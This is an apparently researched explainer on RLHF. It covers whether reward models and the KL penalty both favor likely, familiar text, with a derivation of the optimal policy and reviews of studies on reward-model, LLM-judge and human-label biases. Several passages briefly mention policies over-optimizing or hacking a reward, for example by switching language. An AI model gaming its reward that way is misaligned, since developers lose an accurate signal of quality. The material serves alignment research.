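# When reward models and KL penalties both favor typical text in RLHF

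## What do the reward model and the KL penalty do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of its responses are better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and gives every response a score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well, while a penalty keeps it close to an earlier version of itself. That penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) left open whether reward models' preference for frequent words interacts with the KL penalty. The question matters because the penalty also favors familiar text.

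### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. In the first, developers fine-tune a base model on example answers so that it can answer questions. Before this step, the model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web pages. Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference policy, πref. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

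In the second step people, or other language models, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68 and 72 percent in two early RLHF projects. The reward model turns the picks into numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

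P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds that raters prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two rewards, as *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) notes. When the rewards are equal, raters pick each response half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1, and 52.5 percent when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed picks as probable as it can.

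Only differences between rewards for the same prompt are meaningful here, because the zero point is arbitrary. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, used one reward model to score several public sets of comparisons. The responses that raters had preferred in one set averaged −4.23, while those that raters had rejected in another averaged +12.08. This gap doesn't show that the rejected responses were better, since the prompts differed and the scores share no common zero.

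The third step trains the policy to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖πref), where KL(π‖πref) = E[log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x)]

Both expectations are over responses that the policy generates, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from πref. An optimizer samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well.

Without a KL penalty, Korbak and colleagues argue, if one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives that response every time, because any other response lowers the average reward. This holds even for a flawless reward, so better reward models would not remove the problem. Korbak and colleagues grant that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, but they point out that a full distribution also provides a usable measure of the model's uncertainty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron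 and colleagues, 2025) lists more practical reasons for the penalty: limiting drift away from natural language, over-optimization of the reward (high scores without better responses), and the loss of skills from earlier training. Lambert's examples of training gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that reaches an extremely wrong answer.

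### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write out the divergence and divide by −β, so that maximizing becomes minimizing:

minimize E[log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β]

Now define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), with a constant Z(x) that makes the results sum to one:

π⋆(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

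Substituting π⋆ turns the quantity to minimize into KL(π‖π⋆) − log Z(x). The constant does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions match, so the optimal policy is π⋆ itself. Comparing two responses a and b to the same prompt removes Z(x) and gives the most useful form of the result:

log[π⋆(a)/π⋆(b)] = log[πref(a)/πref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

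Suppose πref gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rarer answer's reward is 0.1 higher, and β is 0.1. The rarer answer's weight grows by a factor of e, from 0.2 to 0.544, and its share becomes 0.544/(0.544 + 0.8), or about 0.40. Its share has doubled, but it is still the less likely answer. The two answers would be equally likely if the reward difference were about 0.14, which is β times log 4. With the original difference of 0.1, the rarer answer's share would be 0.22 if β were 1 and 0.97 if β were 0.02.

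On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer one answer 52.5 percent of the time. If the reward enters training on that scale, this slight preference is enough to double the answer's share. Small biases in a reward model therefore matter, because a small β magnifies them.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with πref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. Evidence should add information that the prior lacks. If part of the reward only reflects what πref already makes likely, the posterior counts the same information twice.

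*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the policy can never produce a response to which πref assigns zero probability, whatever its reward. Language models give nearly every response some probability, so in practice a large enough reward can usually make up for a low starting probability. A response that is a million times less likely than another under πref needs a reward about 13.8β higher to become equally likely.

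### Measuring typical text

"Typical" needs a measure. The natural one for this question is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a stated model gives to a response after a given prompt. Language models produce text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the log-likelihood of a whole response is a sum:

log πref(y|x) = Σₜ log πref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every term is zero or negative, so each further token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the average, or per-token, log-likelihood. Perplexity is exp(−average), and a perplexity of 5 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of even choices among five tokens.

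Perplexity and total log-probability can rank two responses in opposite orders. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and another has 200 tokens with an average of −0.8. The longer response has the lower perplexity, 2.2 against 2.7, so it is more predictable per token. But its total log-probability is −160 against −100, so it is far less likely as a whole. The KL penalty uses the total. Shah and colleagues define it on whole sequences and estimate it by adding up token-level terms. Evidence that a reward model favors low perplexity therefore doesn't show that it favors the same responses as the KL penalty, unless the study also accounts for length.

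Word frequency is a cruder measure that ignores the prompt. Christian and colleagues took their frequencies from a general list of written and spoken English, which gives each word a single value regardless of context. When a user asks for the capital of France in one word, "of" is a very unlikely answer, even though it is far more frequent in English than "Paris". "Photosynthesis" is a rare word, but it is very likely to appear in an answer about how plants make sugar. Frequency and likelihood are surely correlated across many prompts, but the penalty depends only on likelihood.

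The KL penalty and the reward model may favor text that is typical under different models. The penalty is measured against πref, which is usually the fine-tuned model and sometimes, as Lambert notes, a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The reward model may start from a different base model. Text that is typical for one may be less typical for the other, so the two preferences overlap only as far as the models agree on which text is likely.

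### The two halves of the penalty

Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence separates two forces:

−β KL(π‖πref) = β · E[log πref(y|x)] + β · H(π)

The first half is the cross-entropy term, which rewards the policy for responses that are likely under the reference policy. The second half contains the entropy H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always gives the same one. Only the cross-entropy term favors typical text, because the entropy doesn't depend on which responses are typical.

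Left alone, either half would produce something that nobody wants. The cross-entropy term would put all probability on the single likeliest response, and the entropy term would treat every possible string alike. Together they balance exactly at πref, as the answers at 0.8 and 0.2 show. Give both the same reward and leave out the common factor β:

| Policy | Cross-entropy term | Entropy term | Sum |
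|---|---|---|---|
| Always the common answer | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Each answer half the time | −0.92 | 0.69 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 and 0.2, as in πref | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The KL penalty is as large for dropping the rarer answer as for raising it to an equal share. So the penalty as a whole doesn't simply push toward the most common response, although its cross-entropy term does. A reward that also rises with log πref strengthens that term and leaves the entropy term unchanged, which shifts the balance toward the most common response.

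### The same penalty inside direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy straight from pairs of responses. The penalty is still there. Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂:

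−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)] )

The policy now serves as its own reward model, with the same πref and β as before, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the reference policy.

The meaning of β varies between versions of DPO. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two of them. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over the response, while the version for the OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, divides each log-ratio by the response's length and sets β to 5. For two responses of 250 tokens, that has the same effect as a β of 0.02 in standard DPO. A table of β values from different recipes can be badly misleading if nobody checks which version each recipe uses.

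### What current recipes do with it

In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization and says that "most RLHF implementations" use it. Its use varies more in training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct, replaces the reward model. The report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an open model, says that the best strength of the penalty varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results.

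*AGPO* (2026) tested the KL penalty on mathematics by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the penalty coefficient β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. First-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2, 76.8 and 76.3 percent, respectively, and the order was the same on four other mathematics tests. These results are only a mild argument for β = 0, because the gaps were all about a point or two and performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training went on for hundreds of steps. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of the two GPUs used.

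*Rufus-Air* changes the KL coefficient from stage to stage. It is zero for reasoning. For coding it is zero for most of the run and then 10⁻⁶ to guard against instability. It is 10⁻³ for a web-search agent, whose reward comes from another language model acting as judge. In the search stage, the policy's entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and only to 0.94 with it. The penalty limited variety here because the policy was becoming more varied than its starting point, though people often describe the penalty as protecting variety.

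Other experiments give reasons to keep a KL penalty. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained without one got much better at chat but much worse at mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty made training collapse when rewards were sparse. The second result is weak evidence about typical text, because no fixed reference favored familiar wording. The models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the data.

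Some methods keep the KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares periodic resets, in which the current policy becomes the new πref, with a fixed reference and a falling β. If each round reaches its optimum, every reset multiplies the distribution by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds give the same result as a single round with β/k. The two procedures should therefore perform equally well, but the resets did better. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the last round, which a falling β does not ensure.

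A nonzero KL coefficient does not guarantee the pull that the formula describes. Shah and colleagues examined where the estimate of the divergence enters the computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm, subtracts it from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others for the same prompt, popularized adding it to the loss. If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, adding it to the loss contributes a gradient that averages zero, so it exerts no average pull toward πref. GRPO's usual estimate does pull toward πref, but its gradient is biased. For a single token, it is the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(πref‖π), which penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to tokens the reference makes likely. The split into a cross-entropy and an entropy term does not apply to that version. *DeepSeek-V3.2*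 reweights the estimate to remove the bias.

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty can be tiny next to the reward. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows an OLMo 2 recipe that applies length-normalized DPO and then verifiable rewards, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a reward of ten times the checker's score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the optimal policy prefers the wrong answer only if πref makes it more than e^1000 times as likely as the correct one. Correct answers all get the same reward, so the reference policy still determines their relative proportions.

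Most recipes that set β to zero get their reward from an automatic check. Such a check has no learned preference for familiar wording, so typical text would not be favored twice even if the KL penalty stayed. This double counting can occur only where a learned preference and a reference policy act on the same responses, which means RLHF with a reward model and, less visibly, DPO.

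## Do reward models score familiar wording higher?

The reward model adds to the KL penalty's pull toward typical text only if it scores that text higher than its quality warrants. The typicality weight, α, is the reward a response gains per unit of log-likelihood under πref when its true quality stays the same. Most experiments measure only something close to α. They replace likelihood with word frequency, or trained reward models with language models that grade text, and few hold quality fixed.

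### One-word answers

Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as a possible answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two further prompts replaced "greatest" with "best" and "worst".

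Christian and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the score changed with the logarithm of a word's frequency in English. The table counts the reward models in which more frequent words scored significantly higher (p < 0.05), before and after controlling for how positive or negative each word is.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Sentiment controlled |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
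| "greatest" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Without the control, frequent words score higher in most models under every prompt. But positive words tend to be more common in English than negative ones, and they are also better answers to "best" and "greatest", so some of the apparent reward for frequency is reward for a fitting answer. For "worst", the fitting answers are negative and so tend to be rarer, which hides part of the frequency effect. As this explanation predicts, adding the control to the regression lowers the number of models in which frequent words score higher for "best" and "greatest" and raises it for "worst".

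Christian and colleagues liken the result to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often, and conclude that it persists after controlling for sentiment. This holds for "worst" but overstates the result for "best", where eight of the ten models no longer show a significant effect. The control may have reduced the regression's statistical power, because lists of emotional words cover only a small part of any vocabulary. Even so, 15 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt remain significant, compared with about one expected by chance. These 15 results are not independent, because the ten models come from two base families and several share a developer.

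A fixed bonus for common words should be about the same under every prompt, but this one varies. Frequency may partly be a proxy for something the sentiment lists don't measure, such as how abstract a word is. Common words like "love", "life" and "freedom" make more sensible answers than a rarer word like "pathologist", which one model ranked near the bottom.

Rare words can also score very well. The smallest Gemma-based model gave "felicity" 4.47, ahead of lower-case "love" at 4.34, and gave "sonder", a word John Koenig coined in 2012, 4.22. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens, and many of the best were ungrammatical. One ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", to which any language model would assign a very low probability. A search for extremes is weak evidence about ordinary responses, but it shows that a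 high reward doesn't require predictable text.

Christian and colleagues also looked at likelihood given the prompt, which is what the KL penalty uses. They listed the most likely first tokens after the "greatest" prompt for ten Gemma language models. "The" and "A" ranked high on many lists, presumably because they can open a sentence. The base models also ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" high, but none of these appeared among the reward models' top answers. The instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to a usual πref, ranked "Love" at or near the top, as did the smallest Gemma-based reward model. That agreement is hard to interpret because "love" is both a reasonable answer and a likely one.

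### Whole responses

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared rewards with likelihoods for complete responses. They took 2,400 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and two responses to each from a pool that 24 language models had written. Five reward models scored the 4,800 responses. Ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families supplied the log-likelihoods, which Fein and colleagues divided by the length of the response in bytes. They then subtracted what the rest of the panel found:

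Δsₘ(x,y) = sₘ(y|x) − median of s(y|x) over the other nine models

Here sₘ is the log-likelihood per byte under model m. A positive Δsₘ means the response is more predictable under m than under the other models.

For each reward model, the average absolute Spearman correlation between reward and Δsₘ was between 0.08 and 0.12. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Correlations for single pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.37. Squaring these figures gives a rough share of the variation in reward ranks associated with a model's style, about 1 percent on average and 14 percent at most.

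The evidence is mixed. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Four of the five had a close relative in the panel, but each had a weaker correlation with that relative than with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so favoring relatives doesn't fully explain the pattern. For the reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation with its relative was −0.05. Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as contamination by style, but they did not hold quality fixed, and text that a capable model predicts more easily may also be better. Consistent with that explanation, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had negative correlations with all five reward models.

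These numbers don't measure α, because the subtraction in the formula cancels whatever the ten models agree on. If all ten assign a response similarly high probability, Δsₘ is close to zero. Fein and colleagues intended this, since they were looking for model-specific style and treated general commonness as a nuisance. The experiment shows which language model's phrasing a reward model favors, but not whether it also favors phrasing to which every language model assigns high probability.

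### LLM judges and perplexity

Researchers have tested LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare responses, more directly. Developers use judges to label training data for reward models and sometimes to provide the reward itself, so a judge's preference for predictable text could influence a policy in either case.

The best-controlled of these tests used math problems. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters solve the same problems and then judge one another's solutions. They kept only sets in which all three models had reached the same final answer, which left 1,890 solutions, half of them correct. They also dropped solutions where a separate step-checking model disagreed with the label. For each judge, they sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity. In each group, they measured the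 share of wrong solutions the judge accepted minus the share of correct solutions it rejected. The difference is zero if the judge makes both errors at the same rate and positive if it is lenient.

All three judges were more lenient toward low-perplexity solutions (p < 0.05). Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a balance of 66 points on its own solutions and 2.5 on Mistral-7B's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18 on its own, 17 on Qwen's and −30 on Mistral's, so it treated Qwen's text much like its own. Mistral accepted nearly everything. The leniency can't be explained by predictable solutions being correct more often, because errors on correct and incorrect solutions are computed separately. Clarity could still explain it, since a muddled argument is harder to predict and easier to doubt than a clear one, even when both reach the same answer.

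In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families compared responses from the same four families on 194 general prompts, making 9,312 judgments in all. No judge graded its own text. Support for a response was 6.7 percentage points higher from a judge of its own family than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families.

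Awuni and colleagues fitted a statistical model relating each judgment to family, estimated quality, length and several other features. Adding the judge's likelihoods cut the family effect by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale, a reduction they call descriptive, not causal. Likelihood also had its own effect. An advantage of one standard deviation added 0.144 to the log-odds, which would move an evenly divided judge to about 54 percent. The quality estimates came from the panel's own votes, so real differences in quality that these judges missed could still account for the likelihood effect. Noise probably lowers the estimate, because judges changed their pick in 55 percent of pairs when the two responses swapped places, and the analysis counted those pairs as ties.

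The family effect that remains could also have other causes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined only the quarter of texts that each judge found easiest to predict. Judges still favored their own outputs, by a ratio of 1.48 on the coding test LiveCodeBench but only 1.03 on the medical test HealthBench (1 would mean no favoritism). *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that changing a text's stated author changed its score even though the text stayed the same, which familiar wording can't explain. Neither result is evidence against a preference for predictable text, but both are reasons not to measure that preference by how much a judge favors its own family.

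### The opposite pattern across languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that less likely text scored higher. They gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using human translations to keep the content the same. Three of the models were also among the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. Responses tended to score higher in languages with less web text, and English had the lowest average reward. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and its average reward was −0.81.

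Zhou, Resck and colleagues then measured likelihood directly, as the total negative log-likelihood of each response under the reward model's base model. For each combination of four reward models and four kinds of task, they correlated languages' average negative log-likelihoods with their average rewards. The 16 correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.38, so languages with less likely text tended to score higher. Nine correlations were significantly positive, and one, for the Gemma-based model on reasoning tasks, was significantly negative.

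Tokenization accounts for much of the difference in likelihood. A tokenizer built mostly on English splits Hebrew into many more tokens, and each token adds to the total. Under the base model of one Llama-based reward model, the average total was 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, a factor of 2.6. The averages per token were nearly the same, at 33.97 and 33.52. Zhou, Resck and colleagues defend using the total because it depends only on the model and the string, and it is also the quantity that the KL penalty uses. Still, if the average token is equally hard to predict in both languages, the Hebrew text is less likely mostly because it has more tokens. Other differences between these languages, such as script or the amount of training data, could produce the same correlation.

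The per-token figures are also implausibly high. A model that guessed evenly among 128,000 tokens would average 11.8, and a trained model should average far less, but these figures are nearly three times as high. Totals for the Gemma-based reward model were much smaller, from 559 to 954 depending on the language, and they still correlated with reward at 0.51, so the pattern doesn't depend only on the suspect numbers.

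A more basic difficulty is that the prompt and response changed language together. Only reward differences within a prompt are meaningful, so a reward model could add any constant to the scores of all Hindi conversations and still predict its training comparisons equally well. Much of the effect looks like such a constant. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one acceptance threshold for all languages, acceptance rates differed by 33 percentage points on average between the most and least favored languages. Subtracting one number per language reduced the gap to 12 points. Such a constant would have no effect during RLHF unless the policy could raise its reward by switching language, a risk that they raise.

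When answers in two languages compete for the same question, judges usually favor the more predictable answer again. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven LLM judges exam questions with one answer in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, the judges mostly favored the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favored English and others favored the language of the question. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, meaning judges tended to pick the answer with lower perplexity. The preference for English remained when the two answers were equally predictable, so perplexity doesn't fully explain it.

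Scoring responses one at a time rather than in pairs doesn't by itself explain the reversal. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave lower scores to single answers in low-resource languages, the opposite of what Zhou, Resck and colleagues found.

### Within one language

Most RLHF comparisons involve responses in a single language, so the results within each language matter more than the cross-language averages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues also fitted a separate regression of reward on total negative log-likelihood for each language. The table gives the number of languages, out of 23, in which less likely responses scored significantly higher, then the number in which they scored significantly lower. "Hard chat" is a set of chat prompts designed to mislead an evaluator.

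| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 23 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 0 / 7 | 0 / 16 | 19 / 0 | 16 / 0 |
| URM-LLaMA-8B | 0 / 16 | 0 / 23 | 8 / 0 | 23 / 0 |

On chat prompts, the average slope indicates higher scores for more likely text in three of the four models, though it is close to flat in the Gemma-based one. In the Qwen-based model, it indicates higher scores for less likely text. On reasoning and safety prompts, all four models score less likely text higher on average.

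Length could produce much of this. A long, worked-out solution to a math problem has a low total likelihood because it has many tokens, and a reward model may favor it for being thorough. The regressions did not separate length from predictability per token. They also used only the response that raters had rejected for each prompt, so they compare responses to different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and are also easy to score well on.

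### How general and how large?

Fein and colleagues show how much pooling prompts can distort a correlation, though for length instead of likelihood. They had five reward models score 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. The average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.32 with all prompts pooled, but only 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for RLHF, because a policy chooses among responses to one prompt at a time. Their likelihood correlations and the regressions of Zhou, Resck and colleagues both pool prompts, so either could shrink or change sign in a within-prompt test.

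In the same data, a preference for longer responses could cancel a preference for predictable wording, because longer responses tend to be less likely as a whole. Within prompts, four of the five reward models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.17, while the fifth had a correlation of −0.06. On grade-school math, the four newer models preferred shorter responses. When Fein and colleagues had a correct solution padded to nearly three times its length, one model's rate of choosing it over a wrong one fell from 81 to 56 percent.

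The evidence for a preference is strongest for judges that compare answers to the same question, the setting closest to a real choice. These judges tend to favor the answer that is easier for them to predict, and this holds for mathematics, general prompts and multilingual exams. The evidence for trained reward models is weaker. They score common words higher in one-word English answers, but this effect depends heavily on the prompt. In chat, three of four models tend to favor likely text, though length may explain this. The results for reasoning and safety prompts make it unlikely that reward models favor likely text on all kinds of prompts.

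In most of these comparisons, likelihood or perplexity is associated with between about 1 and 16 percent of the variation, including whatever part reflects real quality. The preference looks even smaller when converted into α. Suppose two 200-token responses are equally good, but one has an average log-probability per token that is 0.5 higher, and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher as a result. Their total log-likelihoods differ by 100, so α is 0.002. The effect on the policy, however, depends on how α compares with β, the weight on the KL penalty, and *Rufus-Air* used a β of 0.001 in one of its training stages. With a β that small, a bias that would barely show in a test of the reward model could outweigh the penalty's own pull toward likely text.

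## Does the preference come from human labels or from pretraining?

Reward models could acquire a preference for typical text from human labels or from pretraining. The people who label the training comparisons may favor familiar wording, and a reward model that learns to predict their choices will learn to favor it too. The preference may also exist before the model is trained on any labels. Developers usually make a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, so the network already encodes which text is likely.

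The source of the preference affects how much the reward and the KL penalty overlap. If the preference comes from pretraining, it should follow the likelihoods of the reward model's base model, so the overlap would be greatest when πref shares that base. If it comes from human labels, it should appear in every reward model trained on those labels, whatever the base model.

### Why people might favor familiar text

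In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the preference comes from human labels. They call people's preference for conventional text "typicality bias" and base the idea on several findings from psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after repeated exposure, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968 for things such as made-up words and strangers' faces. Another is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the print color made them easy to read.

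These findings make typicality bias plausible, but they don't show that it affects RLHF labels. Exposure experiments repeat the same item, while a rater usually reads each response once, so only its phrases and structure can be familiar. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues also found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. Raters who read chatbot answers all day may get tired of the stock phrases, which would push their labels away from typical text.

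### Likelihood in human ratings

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which only likelihood could explain the choice:

log-odds(response i is rated more helpful than j) = α (ℓ̄ᵢ − ℓ̄ⱼ)

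Here ℓ̄ is a response's average log-likelihood per token under a base model. A second version used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as another predictor.

| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Rise in win probability from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
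| All, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| All, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so chance does not plausibly explain any of the four estimates. The last column covers a range of two standard deviations. When two responses are equally correct and one is one standard deviation more typical, the more typical one wins about 59 percent of the time.

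These values of α are per unit of average log-likelihood per token, but the KL penalty uses the total over the response. For a 200-token response, dividing 0.57 by 200 gives about 0.003 per unit of total log-likelihood.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also examined four datasets that mostly lack separate correctness scores. For 2,500 pairs from each, they counted how often the preferred response was also the more likely one. The ranges below cover five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

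| Dataset | Who labeled it | Preferred response was likelier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

They describe the shares as consistently 4 to 12 points above the 50 percent expected by chance. That is true of 18 of the 20, but the other two, both for TL;DR, are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above. With 2,500 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest share, 51.6 percent, is hard to distinguish from chance.

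Only TL;DR and HelpSteer2 give evidence purely about people. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so its shares belong with the evidence that LLM judges favor predictable text. The two human-labeled datasets differ noticeably, and TL;DR, which contains summaries, shows at most a small preference for likelier text. The HelpSteer regression suggests a preference of similar size. If differences in likelihood roughly follow a bell curve, the regression's slope implies that the likelier response wins in about 57 percent of pairs with equal correctness.

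The comparisons in the four datasets don't control for correctness, so part of each share may come from likelier responses being more accurate. The larger Gemma and Llama models generally gave higher shares than the smaller ones, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret as a stronger typicality bias under larger models. But larger models are also better at predicting correct answers, which would raise the share even if raters had no preference for familiar text. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* still calls the bias a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of mode collapse, a stronger claim than these correlations can support.

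### Equal correctness is not equal quality

Clarity could explain part of α, as it could explain why LLM judges are lenient toward predictable math solutions. If a correct but garbled answer gets a lower helpfulness score, the difference shows up in the regression as typicality bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on a later dataset in the series, lists helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity among the HelpSteer attributes. Adding scores for the last three to the regression would be a simple check. If α fell sharply, much of the apparent bias would be a preference for clear writing.

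Length is another possible explanation. A language model usually predicts later tokens more easily because it has more context, so longer answers tend to have a higher average log-likelihood. If raters also found longer answers more complete, α would be positive even if they were indifferent to familiar wording.

The regression results suggest that likelihood is related to quality. Combining each odds ratio with its α implies that the difference in likelihood has a standard deviation of about 0.6 for pairs with equal correctness but about 1.3 for all pairs. Responses that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ much more in likelihood. If likelihood is related to correctness, it may well also be related to aspects of quality that the correctness score misses.

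Annotators' explanations rarely mention style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Factors close to the HelpSteer attributes appeared in 90.1 percent of the explanations, stylistic factors in 5.9 percent and agreement with the user in 1.4 percent. The paper attributes this to instructions that told annotators to focus on substance. The low figure for style is weak evidence against a fluency effect, because people are often unaware that fluency affects their judgment. An annotator who finds an answer clear because its phrasing is familiar will probably write only that it is clear.

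It's also debatable whether a preference for fluent text is a bias. In the Osorno experiment it clearly is, since readable print doesn't make a statement true. But someone who asks how to reset a router benefits from an answer that is easy to follow. If the wording helps the reader, its value belongs in the true reward, and α should include only the credit raters give to familiar text beyond that value. The HelpSteer regression can't separate the two, so 0.57 and 0.65 are better treated as upper estimates of the bias in that dataset, unless some omitted difference in quality lowered them.

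### Ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

With a single α, every extra unit of log-likelihood adds the same reward. Studies of how people rate generated text suggest that this does not hold at high likelihoods. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 passages on a five-point scale. The passages were continuations by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and covered a wide range of likelihoods. In the main experiment, which also used GPT-2, every continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so differences in length could not affect total log-likelihood.

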